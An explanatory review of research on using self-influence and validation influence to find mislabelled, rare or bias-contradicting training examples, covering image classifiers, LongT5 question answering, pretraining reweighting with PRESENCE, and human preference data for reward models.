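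About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorization value of 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The images with values near 1 were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, so removing the whole group would eliminate many errors but still reduce accuracy more than random removal. The drop in accuracy shows only the net effect of removing the group, not the share of wrong labels in it.

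To find the source of the benefit, the team looked for pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those were paired with only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

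Some of this benefit comes from the way the dataset was built. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from one series, and inputs in real use would rarely be near-copies of training images. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same series.

A faster version of the experiment failed. It trained one network on all the data, kept its features and retrained only the last layer on each random subset. This found 38 images with memorization above 0.25, whereas retraining the whole network found 18,099. The features had already placed the memorized images close to others with the same label, so the last layer had little left to memorize.

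### What the validation set has to contain

Validation influence can in principle separate rare correct examples from errors, because a useful example lowers the loss on similar validation examples and an error does not. This works only if the validation set contains similar examples. If a bird species makes up one in 10,000 images, a validation set of 1,000 images has about a 10% chance of including it, and a set of 10,000 has a 63% chance. If the species is missing, a correct training photograph of it will have a validation influence near zero, with a sign that depends on chance resemblances to other birds. An isolated photograph with a wrong label can also score near zero.

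Even when the validation set includes the species, averaging over validation images can hide the benefit, just as it can hide a poisoned example's effect on its target. Using the largest effect on any single validation image would reveal the benefit but also pick up more noise.

A random tenth of the CIFAR-100 test set, or 1,000 images, would include only about 89 of the 888 test images that depended on memorized training images. A developer who validated on those 1,000 images would see no clear benefit from most of the rare training images that the other test images depend on.

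Feldman and Zhang draw on an earlier theoretical argument that a learning algorithm cannot reliably tell such unique examples from errors, so it has to memorize both to reach the best accuracy. A human reviewer who knows the species, however, can see that the label is right.

### Expert-checked answers

Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, compared self-influence with experts' judgments on Natural Questions, which pairs real search queries with Wikipedia passages and short answers. Some questions have no answer. Experts had already checked a random sample of 205 examples. The team fine-tuned LongT5, a language model for long inputs, and ranked the training data by self-influence, computed with the Arnoldi method.

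None of the examples with wrong labels ranked in the top 20%, and most were in the middle or at the bottom. Roughly 41 of the 205 checked examples would fall in the top fifth, so finding no wrong labels there suggests that less than about 7% of the labels in that fifth are wrong. The paper cites an estimate of 16% wrong annotations for the whole dataset, although that figure may count errors differently. The sample is too small to give a precise detection rate but large enough to show that wrong labels were not concentrated at the top.

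The results for planted errors were different. The team shuffled 10% of the labels and found 29% of these errors in the top 20% of the ranking and 94% in the top 30%. About 65% of the planted errors were therefore between the top 20% and the top 30%, where they made up about two thirds of the examples. The paper suggests that other, more harmful outliers ranked highest.

Natural errors may rank low because they support one another, as class-dependent errors do. This could happen if annotators tend to overlook the same kind of answer. All the questions that really have no answer also support a wrong "no answer" label. The experiment tested neither explanation.

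Chance differences between training runs probably do not explain the result. The team trained each model twice, changing the batch size, the order of the data and the random initialization. On Natural Questions, 78–88% of the examples in the top tenth were the same both times, depending on the layers and the estimator. On Paracrawl, a very noisy set of German–English sentence pairs from the web, the overlap was 41–65%. A random ranking would give 10%, and an earlier study cited in the paper found an overlap of at most 33% for influence on other examples.

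Rankings changed more when the model changed. Between the base and large versions of LongT5, rankings overlapped by 68% when computed from the first layers and 42% when computed from the last layers. Changing the attention mechanism gave overlaps of 61% and 42%. The last layers had been the most stable on Natural Questions when only the training choices varied, so a stability test on one architecture does not show how well a ranking transfers to another. A stable ranking can also miss the same errors every time.

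### Filtering and changing the order of training

The team then removed the examples with the highest self-influence and retrained the models. The table gives F1 for question answering, BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations) for translation, and accuracy for classifying toxic comments.

| Training data | Test data | Share kept | All data | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 90% | 63.97 | 63.06 |
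| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 98% | 80.17 | 79.72 |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 95% | 20.55 | 23.52 |
| Paracrawl | News articles | 10% | 21.36 | 30.45 |
| Wikipedia comments | Wikipedia comments | 95% | 92.61 | 93.15 |
| Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments | 90% | 95.28 | 95.42 |

The large gains occurred when the test data came from a different source than the training data. Bejan and colleagues suggest that a test set from the same source contains the same systematic errors, so a model scores better if it learns them. Another possible reason is that filtering removes rare examples that matter only for similar test cases. The table shows the best result from three choices of layers, which makes filtering look slightly better than it would be in practice.

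The impressive Paracrawl result depends on trusted data as well as self-influence, because the team computed the scores with a model trained on clean translations. A high score therefore meant that a sentence pair was unusual compared with those translations. Ye and colleagues' method similarly tunes a model on clean examples before scoring.

Filtering requires a cutoff, and the best one varied from 2% to 90% of the data. Instead of filtering, the team also sorted the examples into equal groups by self-influence and used a multi-armed bandit to choose which group to train on at each step. A multi-armed bandit is an algorithm that learns by trial and error which option gives the highest reward. The reward here was either the relative fall in loss or the similarity between the gradients of the training batch and those of a batch of development data. The similarity reward is close to a validation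 influence for the whole batch, so some of these runs combined self-influence and validation influence.

The changing curriculum reached 31.38 BLEU on Paracrawl with 25 groups, about one point more than filtering. On Natural Questions, it reached an F1 of 64.33 with ten groups, slightly above training on all the data. For toxic comments, F1 rose from 67.37 to 70.56 with ten groups, but only to 67.58 with 25. The paper does not report the variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Curricula based on simpler signs of difficulty, such as passage length or word rarity, barely helped with question answering.

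The groups the algorithm chose suggest what high self-influence meant in each dataset. On Paracrawl, it quickly stopped using the 92% of sentence pairs with the highest scores. On the toxic comments, it used the highest-scoring group heavily throughout training, and the model still improved. Many of those comments were presumably useful, but nobody checked their labels.

### Why the preferred direction changes during pretraining

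In pretraining, a language model learns to predict missing pieces of text, so there are no human labels to correct. In *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*, Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023) used self-influence to decide how much weight to give different texts. They avoided validation influence partly because the validation loss in pretraining does not predict how well a model does on later tasks.

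In one study, researchers first tested filtering with mT5, a multilingual model, and a large collection of web pages. They scored the texts with one model, discarded those with the highest self-influence and trained a second model on the rest. The second model beat a model trained on random texts in all ten comparisons. Discarding the texts with the lowest self-influence gave worse results than random selection in all ten. On TyDi QA, a question-answering test, F1 was 57.7 after removing high-scoring texts, 52.8 with random texts and 46.0 after removing low-scoring texts.

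This method requires pretraining two models. To avoid that, the team developed PRESENCE, which changes the weights of the data while a single model trains. It splits each batch into four or eight groups and gives each group's gradient a weight proportional to

exp(τ · s)

where s is the group's self-influence, rescaled so that the groups in a batch have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For the first 100,000 of a million steps, τ is 1, so a group with a score of +1 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with −1. After that, τ is −1, and the group with −1 counts 7.4 times as much.

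The switch occurs because the meaning of a long gradient changes during training. Early on, almost everything is new to the model, and a long gradient marks text from which it can learn a lot. Later, when the model has trained on most common patterns many times, the texts that still produce long gradients are more likely to be garbled or out of place.

The evidence for this order is mixed. In shorter runs of 200,000 steps, favouring high-scoring examples first and low-scoring ones later beat the opposite order in all six comparisons. But that order was the best option in only three of them, and on one test ordinary training beat every form of reweighting. The team chose the switching point by looking at the loss curve and describes the choice as ad hoc.

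In the full runs, PRESENCE improved all 20 results and increased training time by 30%. The larger model's gains are hard to interpret because its run without reweighting had probably gone badly. On XQuAD, another question-answering test, that run reached an F1 of only 64.2, while the smaller model reached 72.9 without reweighting. PRESENCE raised the larger model's F1 to 77.8.

Each group contained 128 texts, so PRESENCE could not identify individual bad texts. The team also did not check whether the texts with reduced weight were faulty. Better results on later tasks show that the weighting helped on average, but they do not measure what share of the bad text it detected.

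### Correct examples that contradict a bias

Developers sometimes want to find unusual examples so they can give them more weight. If almost every seagull in a training set is photographed by the sea, a network may learn to recognize the sea instead of the bird, and the few seagulls photographed in a desert could correct this. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* tries to find such examples. Like mislabelled examples, they are a minority that contradicts what the model has learned.

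Plain self-influence mostly failed to find images that contradicted the bias. In the main tests, they usually made up less than 25% of the images it selected. A desert seagull still has a seagull's wings and beak, so once the network has learned to recognize those features, other seagulls support its label, which they would not do if it were labelled "dog".

The remedy is to compute self-influence on a model that relies on the bias as much as possible. Networks tend to learn the easy shortcut before the real features, so the team stopped training after five epochs. They also used a loss function called generalized cross-entropy, which pushes the model further towards the shortcut by giving more weight to examples it already fits well. The table shows the percentage of selected images that contradicted the bias, with the number selected set to the true number of such images. According to an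 appendix, both versions were trained for five epochs, so the main difference between them here is probably the loss function.

| Dataset | Images that contradict the bias | Plain self-influence | Self-influence on the biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits linked to colours | 0.5% | 31.9 | 92.1 |
| Digits linked to colours | 5% | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| CIFAR-10 classes linked to types of damage | 0.5% | 63.3 | 38.3 |
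| CIFAR-10 classes linked to types of damage | 2% | 20.2 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 classes linked to types of damage | 20% | 41.1 | 69.5 |

The change helped in most cases but made the result much worse for CIFAR-10 at 0.5%, and the paper does not explain why. A developer who does not know the bias could not tell in advance which version would work better.

Repeating the scoring with three models that had different random starts removed many false alarms. Only images that all three models ranked in the top 100 of their class were kept. For CIFAR-10 at 0.5%, the top 1,000 images from one model included about 133 that contradicted the bias. The shared set had about 202 images, of which 92 contradicted the bias. Using the shared set thus kept about 70% of the images that contradicted the bias and dropped almost nine tenths of the others.

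The final step was to fine-tune the original model with extra emphasis on the selected images. On photographs of birds whose backgrounds usually matched their type, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 68.7% to 87.6%. On Civil Comments, a text dataset, the method raised a partly corrected model's accuracy on its worst group from 63.7% to 78.5%, but lowered its average accuracy from 92.6% to 86.9%.

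The team avoided validation influence because building an unbiased validation set would require knowing the bias in advance. Ordinary held-out data would share the bias. If the validation seagulls were also by the sea, a model that relied on the sea to recognize them would have a lower validation loss, and the desert seagulls could look harmful.

### Recent tests on human errors

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested self-influence on models that had already fitted their wrong labels. Its text data included NoisyAG-News, a set of news articles labelled by human annotators. In the version used, 37.8% of the labels were wrong. The correct labels were also available, so the team could measure detection over the whole dataset.

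Averaged over nine combinations of language model and dataset, self-influence and the other standard scores computed from the final model had AUCs of only 53–58%. TracIn self-influence, summed over checkpoints, reached 76.0%, which agrees with the earlier evidence that the estimate fades after memorization. However, six of the nine combinations used planted errors, so the averages only partly measure how well the scores detect human mistakes.

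The team's own score reached 72.3% without checkpoints. It divides each gradient by its total size, much as Hammoudeh and Lowd did, and compares the remaining pattern with the average pattern for each class. It flags an example if the pattern would fit better under another label. Natural errors between similar classes were still hard to detect. On CIFAR-100N, the method found 28% of these errors and 54% of the others.

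Food-101N is a dataset of food photographs with labels taken from web pages. On this dataset, self-influence computed on the final model had AUCs of 80–81% with two kinds of network. Ranking by loss did very slightly better with both, and TracIn reached 85–89%.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested validation influence on preference data. Each example contains two answers from an AI system and a person's judgment of which is more helpful. Developers use such data to train reward models, which then score answers during a language model's training. The team wanted to find cases where people had preferred an answer just because it was long, so they built a validation set in which the better answer was also short.

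Human reviewers then checked the 100 training pairs that looked most harmful, along with 100 random pairs.

| Pairs checked | Wrong label | Correct label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful by validation influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Wrong labels were 3.6 times as common among the flagged pairs, which is good evidence that the score finds real errors. The survey doesn't establish a detection rate, because nobody checked the rest of the ranking. If 13% of labels were wrong in a set of 15,000 training pairs, the size used in the team's tests with planted errors, there would be about 1,950 errors, and the 47 found in the survey would be about 2% of them.

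The 38 correct labels may reflect the choice of validation set. When a long answer really is better, training on that pair still worsens the model's fit to a validation set where the short answer is always preferred. In the tests with planted length bias, the score had an AUC of 80%, which fell to 62% with validation data from a different collection.

Min and colleagues tested the model's confidence in each label, which is related to self-influence, but did not compute self-influence itself. Confidence detected planted length bias less well than validation influence did. Every changed label favoured the longer answer, so training on some of the wrong labels could have raised the model's confidence in the others.

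*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) also found influence estimates promising for filtering human preference data. Gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian, was better than influence functions for finding helpful examples but possibly worse for finding harmful ones. The paper used a single small dataset, so this difference may not hold for other preference data.
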